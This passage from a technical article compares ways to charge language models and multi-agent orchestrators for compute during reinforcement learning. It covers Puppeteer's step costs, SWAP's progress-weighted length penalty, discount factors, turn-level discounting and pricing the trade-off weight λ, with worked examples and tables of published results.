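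The rising factor also makes the order of the calls matter when agents differ in size. Suppose one of the four agents uses three units of compute and the others use one each. If the orchestrator calls the large agent first, the total charge is 0.233. If it calls the large agent last, the charge is 0.327. Both rollouts use six units, but the second needs a success rate 9.4 percentage points higher to earn the same return. This favours calling a strong model to draft an answer over calling it to check one, with no difference in compute to justify the preference.

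### What reaches each decision

The update rule determines whether a schedule of step costs penalizes the particular decisions that incurred them. In the form of REINFORCE that Dang and colleagues give, every decision in a rollout is multiplied by the return of the whole rollout. In the correct four-step example, all four decisions have the same multiplier, 0.812, so the charge for the fourth step affects the earlier decisions as much as the decision to take that step.

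The schedule therefore affects training only through the total charge. With γ = 1, a developer could replace the step costs with a single deduction at the end (0.022 after one step, 0.063 after two, 0.119 after three and 0.188 after four) without changing any update. A constant charge per step would still train the orchestrator differently, because its totals differ for rollouts of one, two or three steps.

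The usual alternative is to multiply each decision by the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. The recursive definition of R_t gives this quantity, which is 0.812, 0.834, 0.875 and 0.931 for the four decisions in the example, since each value excludes the costs of earlier steps. As *llm rl variance* explains, the two forms are the same when the only reward is a pass or fail at the end. With step costs, they differ on individual rollouts. Averaged over many rollouts with γ = 1, they still push the policy in the same direction, because the orchestrator's present choice cannot affect costs already incurred. Return-to-go therefore removes some noise from the updates without changing the goal of training.

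The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists Puppeteer's reward as the team's outcome only, with a learned critic that scores each delegation. The equations in the Puppeteer paper include a compute cost but no critic, so they assign credit to individual decisions less finely than the survey suggests.

Other methods give a decision its own cost signal by running alternatives to it. In *E³-Orch*, the rollouts for a task form a tree. Where the tree branches, Liu and colleagues compare the total cost of what follows each decision. If one branch stops after two agents and another calls two more, they assign the difference in cost to the decision at the fork and leave the decisions that both branches share out of that comparison. COLLATOR's orchestrator writes its whole plan at once, so Chen and colleagues change one field of the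 plan, execute both versions and compare their total rewards, which count both accuracy and compute. The sign of the difference shows which value of the field was better. Each comparison requires extra agent runs during training, which Puppeteer's single multiplier avoids.

### Puppeteer's results

Dang and colleagues tested Puppeteer with two pools of agents. The large pool includes GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, and the small pool consists of open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some agents plan, some criticise or revise, and one ends the rollout. The four tasks are GSM-Hard (arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), SRDD (writing software to a specification) and CommonGen-Hard (writing coherent sentences that connect unrelated concepts). The table gives scores from the early and late phases of training,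 with λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

| Task | Large agents, early | Large agents, late | Small agents, early | Small agents, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | 0.6600 | 0.7000 | 0.5600 | 0.5400 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.7400 | 0.8300 | 0.5700 | 0.6300 |
| SRDD | 0.6191 | 0.7637 | 0.6653 | 0.6266 |
| CommonGen-Hard | 0.7381 | 0.7987 | 0.7139 | 0.7333 |
| Average | 0.6893 | 0.7731 | 0.6273 | 0.6324 |

All four scores rose with large agents, but with small agents two rose, two fell and the average barely changed. The small size of the models doesn't fully explain this, because when every agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B, all four scores rose and the average went from 0.5068 to 0.6147. The all-Llama version started much lower than the mixed pool and still finished below it.

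The individual scores are probably quite noisy. Training used 200 samples, and Dang and colleagues split the run into two phases to score it. If the phases were equal, each accuracy figure is based on about 100 questions and has a standard error of about five points. The two-point fall on GSM-Hard could then easily be chance, and even the nine-point rise on MMLU-Pro would be less than two standard errors of the difference.

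Token use fell during training in almost all settings. With the large pool, the orchestrator learned to end the rollout sooner, so it called fewer agents. With the small pool, it called roughly the same number of agents and saved tokens mainly by choosing ones that used fewer tokens. Dang and colleagues attribute this difference to ability, arguing that strong agents can finish early without loss of quality while weak ones need the full sequence.

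That difference matters for the choice of schedule because the logarithmic factor depends on the step number, while F depends on the agent. Where the number of steps hardly changed, the savings must have come largely through F, and a constant charge per unit of compute would probably have produced a similar result. The single-model experiments support this reading. When all the small agents ran on the same 8B model, token use fell on some tasks and showed no consistent trend on others. Dang and colleagues suggest that agents sharing a model differ too little in compute use for the orchestrator to find ones that use less.

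The experiments do not compare the logarithmic schedule with any other. They compare values of λ, where a larger value puts more emphasis on saving compute, for only one configuration on MMLU-Pro. Comparing early and late scores does not isolate the effect of the charge either, because the orchestrator was also learning to answer correctly. Dang and colleagues expect that without the cost term the system would revert to large-scale collaboration, "albeit with potentially further improvements in performance".

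The paper is inconsistent about its default settings. The text gives a rollout length of four and up to three parallel explorations, but the caption of the figure comparing these settings gives a width of four and a depth of two. This discrepancy affects the charge for each step. With φ = 2 and F = 1, the unweighted charges for the two steps are 0.405 and 0.693, the full charge is 0.110 instead of 0.188, and the second step has to add 6.9 points to offset its charge. In the same figure, going beyond the default depth or width used more tokens and sometimes lowered accuracy, which shows that a hard limit can partly replace a charge.

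For some tasks, the ratio of performance to token cost did not clearly improve during training. Dang and colleagues suggest that the 200 samples may have been too few for the orchestrator to find good arrangements, and that the step limit may have been too tight for weak agents. If the limit was too tight, a charge that rises with the step number would make the problem worse, because it is highest on the later steps that weak agents need most.

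### Charging steps that make little progress

A step's position is at best a rough guide to its usefulness. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measure usefulness directly and put most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least. Their method, SWAP, is for a single model that writes long reasoning. They cut each response's reasoning into at most 25 steps of about 350 tokens, ending each step at a line break. After each step, they compute the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, given what it has written so far. In the model they started from, most steps hardly changed this probability, and only 4% raised it by more than 0.5.

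The penalty starts from the length of the whole response. For each prompt, the target length is the median length of the correct responses in the group. A response of length L that exceeds the target incurs a total penalty of

P = λ · (L − L_target) / L_target

and a response within the target incurs none. SWAP then divides P among the steps. If g_k is the change in the log-probability of the correct answer over step k, that step's share is

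w_k ∝ exp(−g_k / τ)

where the shares add up to 1 and the temperature τ controls how unequal they are. A step that raises the probability has a small share, and one that leaves it unchanged or lowers it has a large share. Each step also earns a progress reward, Δ_k, equal to the amount by which it lifts the log-probability above its previous best. The full reward for the step is Δ_k − P · w_k.

In the hard question from the running case, the model starts with a 0.30 chance of a correct answer. This example assumes that it uses 1,000 tokens on the set-up, 1,000 on the solution and another 1,000 on a check that changes nothing. It also assumes that each stretch is one step, that the answer is a single token whose probability equals the chance of success, and that the target is 2,000 tokens, with λ = 1 and τ = 1. The response is 50% over its target, so P = 0.5.

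| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Gain in log-probability | SWAP's charge | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the equations | 0.32 | 0.065 | 0.196 | 0.167 |
| Solve them | 0.70 | 0.783 | 0.095 | 0.167 |
| Check again | 0.70 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.167 |

The set-up's penalty is almost as large as the redundant check's, because neither step does much for the answer when the model writes it. SWAP offsets this by crediting each token with the rewards of its own step and of all later steps in the response. Before normalisation, those sums are 0.35 for the set-up, 0.48 for the solution and −0.21 for the check. The set-up's sum is higher than the check's because it includes the reward for the solution that the set-up made possible, whereas nothing useful follows the check.

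Li and colleagues normalise the step rewards over the correct responses to the same prompt and add the resulting advantage, weighted by 0.3, to the usual GRPO advantage for correctness. They apply the step term only to correct responses, so a wrong answer is not penalised for its length, although the GRPO term still makes it less likely.

To test the design, they trained variants of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks.

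| Variant | How it charges for length | Accuracy, % | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No further training | 47.7 | 9,775 |
| No-Penalty | Progress reward, no charge | 52.5 | 5,726 |
| Outcome-Only | One penalty on the whole response, no step rewards | 48.6 | 4,251 |
| Static-Penalty | The same charge on every step | 49.1 | 2,250 |
| Uniform-Penalty | P, split equally among the steps | 53.4 | 4,676 |
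| SWAP | P, weighted towards steps with little progress | 53.4 | 3,486 |

The closest comparison is with Uniform-Penalty, which has the same kind of total penalty as SWAP and differs only in how it divides that penalty over steps. SWAP reached the same average accuracy with 25% fewer tokens. It was slightly ahead on four of the five benchmarks, but on AIME 2025 it scored 23.3%, below Uniform-Penalty's 25.4% and marginally below the original model's 23.5%.

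Static-Penalty produced by far the shortest responses but lost accuracy, especially on competition problems. On AIME 2024 it scored 25.2% with 3,264 tokens, while SWAP scored 33.9% with 4,915. The break-even rule predicts this result for a fixed charge. Part of SWAP's advantage over Static-Penalty comes from its target, which rises with the length of the correct answers to each prompt. Uniform-Penalty has the same kind of target. The comparison also covers only one strength of static charge. A smaller charge might have kept more of the accuracy, and a larger λ might have shortened Uniform-Penalty's responses to SWAP's length. Without a range of weights for each variant, the results show only that SWAP is better at the settings tested, which doesn't establish that it is better at every length.

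SWAP shortened the original model's responses by 64%, but No-Penalty shortened them by 41% without charging for length, so much of the saving didn't come from the penalty. Ordinary GRPO, with neither step rewards nor a penalty, also shortened responses during training, to around 5,500 tokens. Splitting a penalty equally across steps shortened responses by 18% relative to No-Penalty's 5,726 tokens, and weighting it by progress shortened them by 39%.

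Training on the step rewards alone, without the GRPO advantage for correctness, reduced accuracy to 45.4%, below that of the original model. Li and colleagues found the best balance when the weight on the step term was between 0.2 and 0.4. Above about 0.4, accuracy on the two AIME sets dropped sharply. On the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, SWAP raised average accuracy from 64.2% to 66.8% and halved the length of responses to 4,072 tokens. The strongest alternative, LASER-D, which adjusts a reward for the length of the whole response, was close behind at 66.7% with 4,573 tokens, so SWAP used 11% fewer tokens. Li and colleagues compared SWAP with static and uniform charges only on the smaller model.

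The definition of a step can matter as much as the charge. Shortening steps from 350 to 150 tokens lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, from 86.5% to 83.6%, because short fragments of useful reasoning often show no gain on their own. Lengthening steps from 350 to 650 tokens increased response length on AIME 2024 from 4,915 to 7,658 tokens and lowered accuracy from 33.9% to 29.0%, because long steps mix useful and useless reasoning that the charge cannot separate.

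SWAP also needs a known correct answer for every training problem and must compute that answer's probability up to 26 times per response, once before the reasoning and once after each step. An orchestrator that writes software or reports has no single correct answer, so to charge its steps by progress, a developer would need something like PFedMA's quality score after every call. Errors in that score would affect which calls look wasteful.

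## Choosing a discount factor

All the charges so far subtract from the reward, whereas a discount factor γ below 1 multiplies it, so longer correct answers receive less reward even when λ = 0. If γ applies once per token, a correct answer of K tokens receives a reward of γ^K and a wrong answer receives 0.

| γ per token | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 15,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
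| 0.99999 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.861 |
| 0.9999 | 0.980 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.223 |
| 0.999 | 0.819 | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

The reward halves every 0.69/(1 − γ) tokens, which is about 6,900 tokens at γ = 0.9999. A γ that suits 200-token answers can therefore reduce the reward for 5,000-token answers to almost nothing.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1, and calls the use of γ < 1 to regularise length "largely unexplored". Reinforcement learning needs a discount when a task can go on forever, because the total reward might otherwise be infinite. A language model's answer always ends, so its total reward is finite even with γ = 1.

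### The break-even gain under a discount

Suppose again that a policy can stop now, with a chance p of a correct answer, or write ΔK more tokens and raise the chance to p′. The discount on the tokens already written applies to both options and cancels. Continuing is better exactly when

p′ · γ^ΔK > p

With a discount factor γ close to 1, using ΔK more tokens is worthwhile only if the gain in the success rate p, as a fraction of p, exceeds about (1 − γ) · ΔK. An additive charge requires the same gain in percentage points whatever the starting rate. With an additive charge of λ = 0.1 per thousand tokens, a further thousand tokens break even if they raise the success rate from 0.30 to 0.40, or from 0.90 to 1.00. With discounting at γ = 0.9999, they break even if they raise it from 0.30 to 0.332, or from 0.90 to 0.995.

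A discount therefore penalizes compute less on hard questions. In the running case, the best policy answers the easy question at once and reasons about the hard one for any γ between about 0.99957 and 0.99997. This range corresponds to a 1 − γ of 0.028 to 0.43 per thousand tokens, whereas the additive charge must be between 0.026 and 0.205 per thousand tokens to produce the same policy.

The discounted return also never falls below zero. With the additive charge, Qwen3-4B's expected return on AIME 2024 was −0.64. With γ = 0.9999, it would be about 0.18 if every answer had the average length of 13,541 tokens, compared with 0 for a blank answer. A quick guess could still have a higher expected return, but only if it were right more than 18% of the time.

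### Accuracy first, then length

The main theoretical case for discounting comes from Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. If p is a policy's success rate and L is the average length of its successful answers, its expected return is approximately

p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

The formula has L − 1 because the discount starts after the first token. The linear approximation's error is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)², where H is the token limit. At γ = 0.9999, this bound is 0.02 for a limit of 2,000 tokens but exceeds 1 for a limit of 16,000, so the exact power, γ^(L − 1), is safer for long reasoning.

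As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks towards zero, so the success rate decides which policy is best and length matters only between equally accurate policies. This can be expressed through Blackwell optimality, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor from some value up to 1. In this setting, any such policy provably has the highest success rate available and, among the policies with that success rate, the shortest successful answers on average.

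How close to 1 γ must be depends on the alternatives. Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time in 1,000 tokens and another 85% of the time in 2,000. The second is better only if

0.85 · γ^2000 > 0.80 · γ^1000

which requires γ to exceed about 0.99994. At γ = 0.9999 the less accurate policy wins, by 0.724 to 0.696. A third policy that succeeded 85% of the time in 1,800 tokens would beat the second at any γ below 1, because it gives up nothing for its brevity.

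Ayoub and colleagues argue that the theorem casts doubt on the claimed trade-off between accuracy and length. The theorem does show that a discount can remove tokens that add nothing to accuracy. In the running case, however, its ordering holds only for γ above 0.99997, where the best policy reasons about both questions. Using 1,950 fewer tokens on the easy question lowers accuracy there by five points, and a developer who wants that trade-off has to choose a γ outside the range the theorem covers.

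The theorem assumes a limit on length and a single reward at the end, which is 0 or 1 and always the same for the same answer. It therefore doesn't cover a judge that grades quality between 0 and 1. The proof that a Blackwell optimal policy exists also assumes a finite set of policies. But a network's weights can vary continuously, so the set of policies in training is infinite. The argument is therefore about the model as deployed with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, because only finitely many such policies exist. This part of the argument doesn't cover models that sample their tokens.

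The paper also derives a value of γ that is guaranteed to be close enough to 1, but the gap between that value and 1 shrinks extremely fast as the number of states grows. Each possible token sequence is a state, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^10,000 sequences of 2,000 tokens. In practice, developers have to find γ by experiment.

### The training procedure and its results

Ayoub and colleagues trained with GRPO on the reward

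R = γ^K · (correctness reward) + (formatting reward)

where K counts only the tokens between the tags that mark the reasoning. The model keeps the full formatting reward however long it reasons. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.5 to 1 point. The model sometimes left out tags that the answer checker needed, or shortened the answer itself, for example by dropping zeros from a long number.

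Because a discount pushes the model to stop early, a policy that changes too fast can lose its ability to reason. The paper therefore adds a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, and periodically replaces that copy with the current policy. This limits the size of each change without permanently tying the model to its starting point. The paper tunes the strength of the penalty and the timing of the replacements on the undiscounted run, then reuses both settings with the discount.

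They suggest choosing γ by bisection, lowering it until training accuracy begins to fall below that of the undiscounted run and then narrowing the interval. For each model and dataset, they report the setting with the shortest responses among those that matched or exceeded the undiscounted training accuracy. In the running case, this search would stop near 0.99997, because any lower γ reduces accuracy on the easy question. This method suits a developer who will accept no loss of accuracy, but every trial value requires a training run.

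Because its responses are shorter, a discounted run also trains on fewer tokens for the same number of questions. Where this mattered, the discounted run got more rollouts per question, or the undiscounted run got fewer. This makes the token counts comparable, but the additional rollouts may themselves improve accuracy.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, %, γ = 1 | Accuracy, %, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
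|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |
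| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 |

On GSM8K, responses became 22% shorter for Qwen2.5 7B and 13% shorter for Llama 3 8B, with almost no change in accuracy. These results are the most reliable because each is an average over three training runs and ten evaluation runs. Results on the harder sets are mixed. Accuracy rose by about ten points on AMC 2023, an American school competition, but that is only about four of the set's 40 problems. On OLYMPIAD, both models lost a little accuracy.

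These responses average between 109 and 1,264 tokens, which is short for reasoning models. A separate series of runs with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K confirmed that setting γ too far below 1 shortens responses but lowers accuracy. None of the experiments tests the method on responses of 10,000 tokens, where a small error in γ does much more damage. The results tables also omit the γ selected for each model, so a developer cannot copy it from them.

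### Discounting compared with a charge per token

Ayoub and colleagues state that a small negative reward per step is equivalent to discounting in this setting. The two can match exactly on correct answers but differ on wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues consider a charge of 1 − γ per token, which totals 1 − γ^L over an answer of L tokens if the charge is itself discounted. A correct answer with a reward of 1 then scores γ^L, as it would under discounting alone. A wrong answer has a reward of 0, so the charge lowers its score to γ^L − 1. At γ = 0.9999, a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens would score −0.39 with the charge and 0 with discounting alone.

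The expected returns show the difference. To a first approximation, they are

discount: p − (1 − γ) · p · (length of successes)

charge: p − λ · [p · (length of successes) + (1 − p) · (length of failures)]

A discounted objective has no equivalent of the last term. The term is zero when every attempt succeeds, as in a shortest-path problem where the traveller always arrives. Language models often fail, so the two objectives can rank policies differently.

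Suppose policies A and B each answer half the questions correctly. A uses 1,000 tokens when it succeeds and 5,000 when it fails. B uses 1,200 when it succeeds and stops after 1,500 when it fails.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average tokens, all attempts | 3,000 | 1,350 |
| Return at γ = 0.9999, no charge | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Return at λ = 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, γ = 1 | 0.200 | 0.365 |

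The discount favours A, although A uses more than twice as many tokens. Moving γ closer to 1 doesn't change this, because A's successful attempts are shorter than B's at any γ. The charge still favours B when λ is smaller. The claimed equivalence therefore holds only for the first half of the theorem's ordering. A small enough charge puts accuracy first, as a discount does, but it breaks ties by the length of all attempts rather than only the successful ones.

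Neither a discount nor a correct-only penalty directly limits the tokens a model spends on a question it gets wrong, and Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) note in *Learning When to Think* that wrong answers tend to be markedly longer than correct ones. Some of the saving on correct answers may carry over to wrong ones, because a model often can't predict, while writing an answer, whether it will be correct. A developer who pays for every token still has a reason to penalize the tokens spent on wrong answers, but doing so can contribute to reward collapse.

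### Using a discount and a charge together

The Puppeteer reward, which charges an orchestrator more for later steps, uses both, and its discount reduces the terminal reward and the later charges alike. In the four-step example with γ = 1, going from two steps to four had to raise the success rate by about 12.5 points. With γ = 0.99, four steps are better than two when

0.99² · p_4 − p_2 > 0.1 · (0.99 · 0.560 + 0.99² · 0.693)

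where p_2 and p_4 are the success rates after two and four steps. If the orchestrator succeeds 60% of the time after two steps, it needs 73.8% after four, a gain of 13.8 points. If it succeeds 30% of the time after two, the required gain is only 13.2 points, because the discount takes a share of a smaller expected reward.

Discounting the reward alone would have raised the break-even gain to 14.0 points at 60%. Discounting the later charges as well lowers it by 0.2 points. That effect is negligible over four steps, but over the 50 steps that Dang and colleagues allow in ALFWorld, the last charge would count for only 61% of its stated amount. A γ below about 0.81 would undo the schedule in the example, because the discounted charge for the fourth step would be lower than the one for the third.

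Using both a per-token charge and a per-token discount penalizes the length of a correct answer twice. With λ = 0.1 per thousand tokens and γ = 0.9999, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns a reward of 0.637, compared with 0.800 under the charge alone and 0.819 under the discount alone. When λ and 1 − γ are small, each token in a correct answer lowers the reward by about λ + (1 − γ), with λ expressed per token.

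Discounting weakens the charge for long wrong answers. The discounted charges on a rollout cannot total more than λ/(1 − γ), however long it lasts. At the same λ with γ = 0.999, the limit is 0.1. A wrong answer has incurred 99% of that by 5,000 tokens, so further tokens add almost nothing. A developer who wants to charge for failed attempts therefore has good reason to keep γ at 1 and set the size of the charge through λ alone.

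### Discounts that vary

A single γ applies the same discount per token to every question. Kassenaar and colleagues object that this puts equal pressure for brevity on easy and hard questions. The running case shows that the best policy can still be selective under one γ, provided the model can judge difficulty. Their method makes that judgement explicit by having the model's first token select one of three modes. A correct answer of L tokens earns 1.3 · γ^L in the quick-answer mode, 1.2 · γ^L in the brief-reasoning mode and an undiscounted 1.0 in the long-reasoning mode.

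The two discounts, γ of roughly 0.99984 and 0.99994, were set so that the quick mode earns the highest reward up to about 800 tokens and the brief mode does from there to about 3,000. Quick answers longer than 1,024 tokens and brief-reasoning answers longer than 3,000 count as wrong. GRPO's division by the standard deviation was also removed, because it inflates the tiny differences in reward that a discount creates between correct answers.

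With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, this cut the average response on MATH-500 from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The comparison is with the model before training, so the reduction also reflects the hard limits and the reinforcement learning itself. An earlier version with two modes failed on Countdown, a number puzzle, where the questions were about equally difficult and the model settled on one mode for all of them.

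SHAPE, the method of Ai and colleagues, varies the discount within an answer. It divides each response into 8 or 16 segments, with the cuts at points where the model is unsure of its next token. At each cut, the model has to answer at once several times, and the share of correct answers estimates Φ, the chance of success from there. A segment of L_k tokens then has the discount

γ_k = 1 − (1 − γ_min) · L_k / L_ref

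but never less than γ_min, which is 0.9 by default. L_ref is a reference length that the developer chooses. The segment's advantage is

outcome reward + 0.3 · (γ_k · Φ_after − Φ_before)

The bracket equals the gain in Φ minus (1 − γ_k) · Φ_after. Ai and colleagues call this deduction a "reasoning tax". It rises with the segment's length and the chance of success, so writing more is penalized most when the model is probably already right. The table applies the formula to the hard question in the running case and then to a redundant check, assuming L_ref is 1,000 tokens.

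| Segment | Φ before and after | γ_k | Gain | Tax | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the equations, 1,000 tokens | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.900 | 0.020 | 0.032 | −0.012 |
| Solve them, 950 tokens | 0.32, 0.70 | 0.905 | 0.380 | 0.067 | 0.314 |
| Check again, 1,000 tokens | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.070 | −0.070 |

The set-up improves the chance of success, yet its bracket is negative. Ai and colleagues see this reversal of sign as the danger of a low γ. They estimate Φ from eight answers, so the smallest improvement near the end is from 7/8 to 1, and its bracket is positive only if γ exceeds 0.875. This limit depends on the number of answers. With sixteen, the last improvement would be from 15/16 to 1 and the limit would be 0.9375, which is above their default γ. In a correct response, the outcome reward of 1 also outweighs any reversal, because the bracket is multiplied by 0.3.

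Their tests with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2024 and 2025 fit this looser reading. Lowering γ_min from 0.9 to 0.8 cut tokens by a further 7% to 8%. At 0.7 the cut was 26% to 28%, but performance collapsed. The authors call that collapse mathematically inevitable because 0.7 is below their limit, but 0.8 is also below it, and they report no collapse there. A fixed discount of 0.9 on every segment used 13% more tokens than SHAPE on AIME 2024 and 22% more on AIME 2025. This supports tying the discount to length, because a fixed discount penalizes short and long segments equally.

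The SHAPE paper reports that plain GRPO produced a cluster of responses near the 32,000-token limit on hard problems, and that SHAPE largely removed it. The paper attributes this to the tax ending hopeless attempts early. But the formula sets the tax as a fraction of Φ, which is close to zero in a hopeless attempt, so the tax is close to zero too. The improvement more likely comes from another part of the method, such as the credit for segments that make progress.

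### Discounting by turn

An agent that uses tools works in turns, each consisting of some text, an action and the tool's reply. A developer can apply γ once per turn, which makes ordinary-looking values severe. If a turn takes 500 tokens, γ = 0.95 per turn is about the same as 0.9999 per token. A turn of 50 tokens reduces the value of later rewards by the same factor as a turn of 2,000.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a search agent that averages 23 reasoning steps per task. In a correct rollout of T steps, step i earns r · γ^(T − i), so the last step gets the full reward and the first step gets the least. When two rollouts are both correct, the early steps of the shorter one earn more, which Moonshot AI says encourages "shorter, more efficient exploration". Moonshot AI states only that γ is between 0 and 1, and reports no comparison with an undiscounted run. The choice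 of γ matters at this length, because the first step of a 23-step rollout would earn 80% of the full reward at γ = 0.99 but 32% at γ = 0.95. Moonshot AI also found that an agent with better memory management took 30% more steps and performed better as a result, so a strong discount could suppress useful searching.

In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) show that discounting by turn can work well. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to guess a number between 1 and 50, with a hint of "higher" or "lower" after each guess. The best strategy is to halve the range each time, which needs at most six guesses. With γ = 0.9, the model learned to do this. With γ = 0.999, it used all ten guesses in the paper's example and repeated one of them. The discount explains the difference, because finishing in six guesses instead of ten raises the first guess's discounted reward by 52% at γ = 0.9 but only 0.4% at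 γ = 0.999.

The same paper argues that GRPO effectively fixes γ at 1 when it treats a whole interaction as one action. That is true of the usual reward, but a developer can multiply the final reward by γ^T before GRPO compares the rollouts, as the token-level methods do. GRPO in this form still cannot give each turn its own discounted return.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (*ProCredit*, 2026) tested a discount on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks across simulated apps. Agents often need many turns there, whereas extra turns in the guessing game are always wasted. The researchers' method reruns the task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any additional checks passed. They compared γ = 0.95 with γ = 1 at three model sizes, with three training runs each.

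| Model | Tasks completed, %, γ = 1 | Tasks completed, %, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.5 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.2 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 78.7 | 65.1 |

They explain the loss as a "length tax". An extra turn that changes nothing cuts the discounted value of later rewards by a fraction 1 − γ in every earlier turn's return, or 5% at γ = 0.95. Among groups in which every attempt at a task succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average return in 92% to 94%, compared with 5% to 16% at γ = 1.

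The results by difficulty, here for the 9B model, show where the discount did harm.

| Tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, %, γ = 1 | Success, %, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2 | 88.6 |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7 | 64.8 |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4 | 9.8 |

The break-even rule gives a check on whether the discount justified these losses. At γ = 0.95, seven more turns are worth taking if they raise the success rate by about 44% in relative terms. On hard tasks, the undiscounted model took seven more turns and succeeded twice as often, so longer attempts would have scored better even by the discounted measure. On easy tasks the shorter attempts scored better, and on medium tasks the two were nearly level. The check is approximate because the turn counts include failed attempts, but it suggests that on hard tasks training did not maximize its own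 objective. Ma and colleagues tested no value between 0.95 and 1, so their results rule out a strong discount on long tasks but leave open whether a mild one, such as 0.995, would save turns without lowering the success rate.

Some systems discount by turn for reasons unrelated to length. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) does so to make each turn's return reflect the order in which rewards arrive. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write programs for graphics processors and improve them over four turns. Each turn earns its own program's score plus 0.4 times the next score, 0.16 times the one after and so on. If the first program fails and the next two score 0.8 and 1.3, the first turn earns 0.53 for leading to them. In tests over eight turns, summing the scores with γ = 0.4 worked better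 than with γ = 0.8.

Every training rollout in *Kevin* has the same number of turns, so the model cannot raise its return by stopping early, and a low γ does not shorten the rollouts. For an agent that chooses when to stop and is rewarded only at the end, γ = 0.4 would make another turn worthwhile only if that turn multiplied the chance of success by more than 2.5.

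## Choosing a fixed trade-off weight

After settling the unit of cost, the schedule and the discount, a developer must still choose the size of λ. A value copied from a paper, such as Puppeteer's 0.1, means little without its unit of cost, so it is better to start by deciding how much accuracy to give up for a given saving in compute.

### λ as a price

Suppose a developer would accept one more wrong answer per hundred questions to save 500 tokens on each question. This trades 0.01 of accuracy for 500 tokens, so λ is 0.02 per thousand tokens.

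A developer who can put a monetary value on a mistake can calculate the price. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, score each answer by what it costs the user:

reward = −(compute bill + price of latency × waiting time + price of error, if the answer is wrong)

The price of error is what the user would pay to avoid one wrong answer. Dividing everything by the price of error and adding 1 gives a return of the usual form:

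return = r − (compute bill + price of latency × waiting time) / (price of error)

The weight on each dollar of compute is therefore 1 divided by the price of error. The table uses an assumed price of $2 per million tokens and excludes waiting time.

| Price of one error | λ per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| $0.02 | 0.1 |
| $0.10 | 0.02 |
| $1 | 0.002 |
| $333 | 0.000006 |

The λ of 0.1 in the running case thus corresponds to a price of two cents per wrong answer. The last row is Zellinger and Thomson's estimate for a medical diagnosis. They take $500,000 as the average cost of a malpractice suit and estimate that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a suit. The estimate covers only what the provider pays, so counting the harm to patients would raise the price of error and lower λ further.

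They also compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones on difficult questions from MATH. At 2025 prices, and with waiting time free, the reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.01. With waiting time at $10 per minute, the threshold rose to $10. At 100 tokens per second, a thousand tokens take ten seconds. That wait costs $1.67, over 800 times the $0.002 price of the tokens. A developer with impatient users may therefore need a much larger λ than one based on compute prices alone.

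Zellinger and Thomson conclude that for most meaningful human tasks, errors cost far more than running the model. If so, many developers should use a very small λ, which mainly removes tokens that add nothing to accuracy. Developers often don't need to know the exact price of an error. In the running example, answering the easy question immediately and reasoning about the hard one is best for any price between about one and eight cents.

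### Converting the price and sweeping around it

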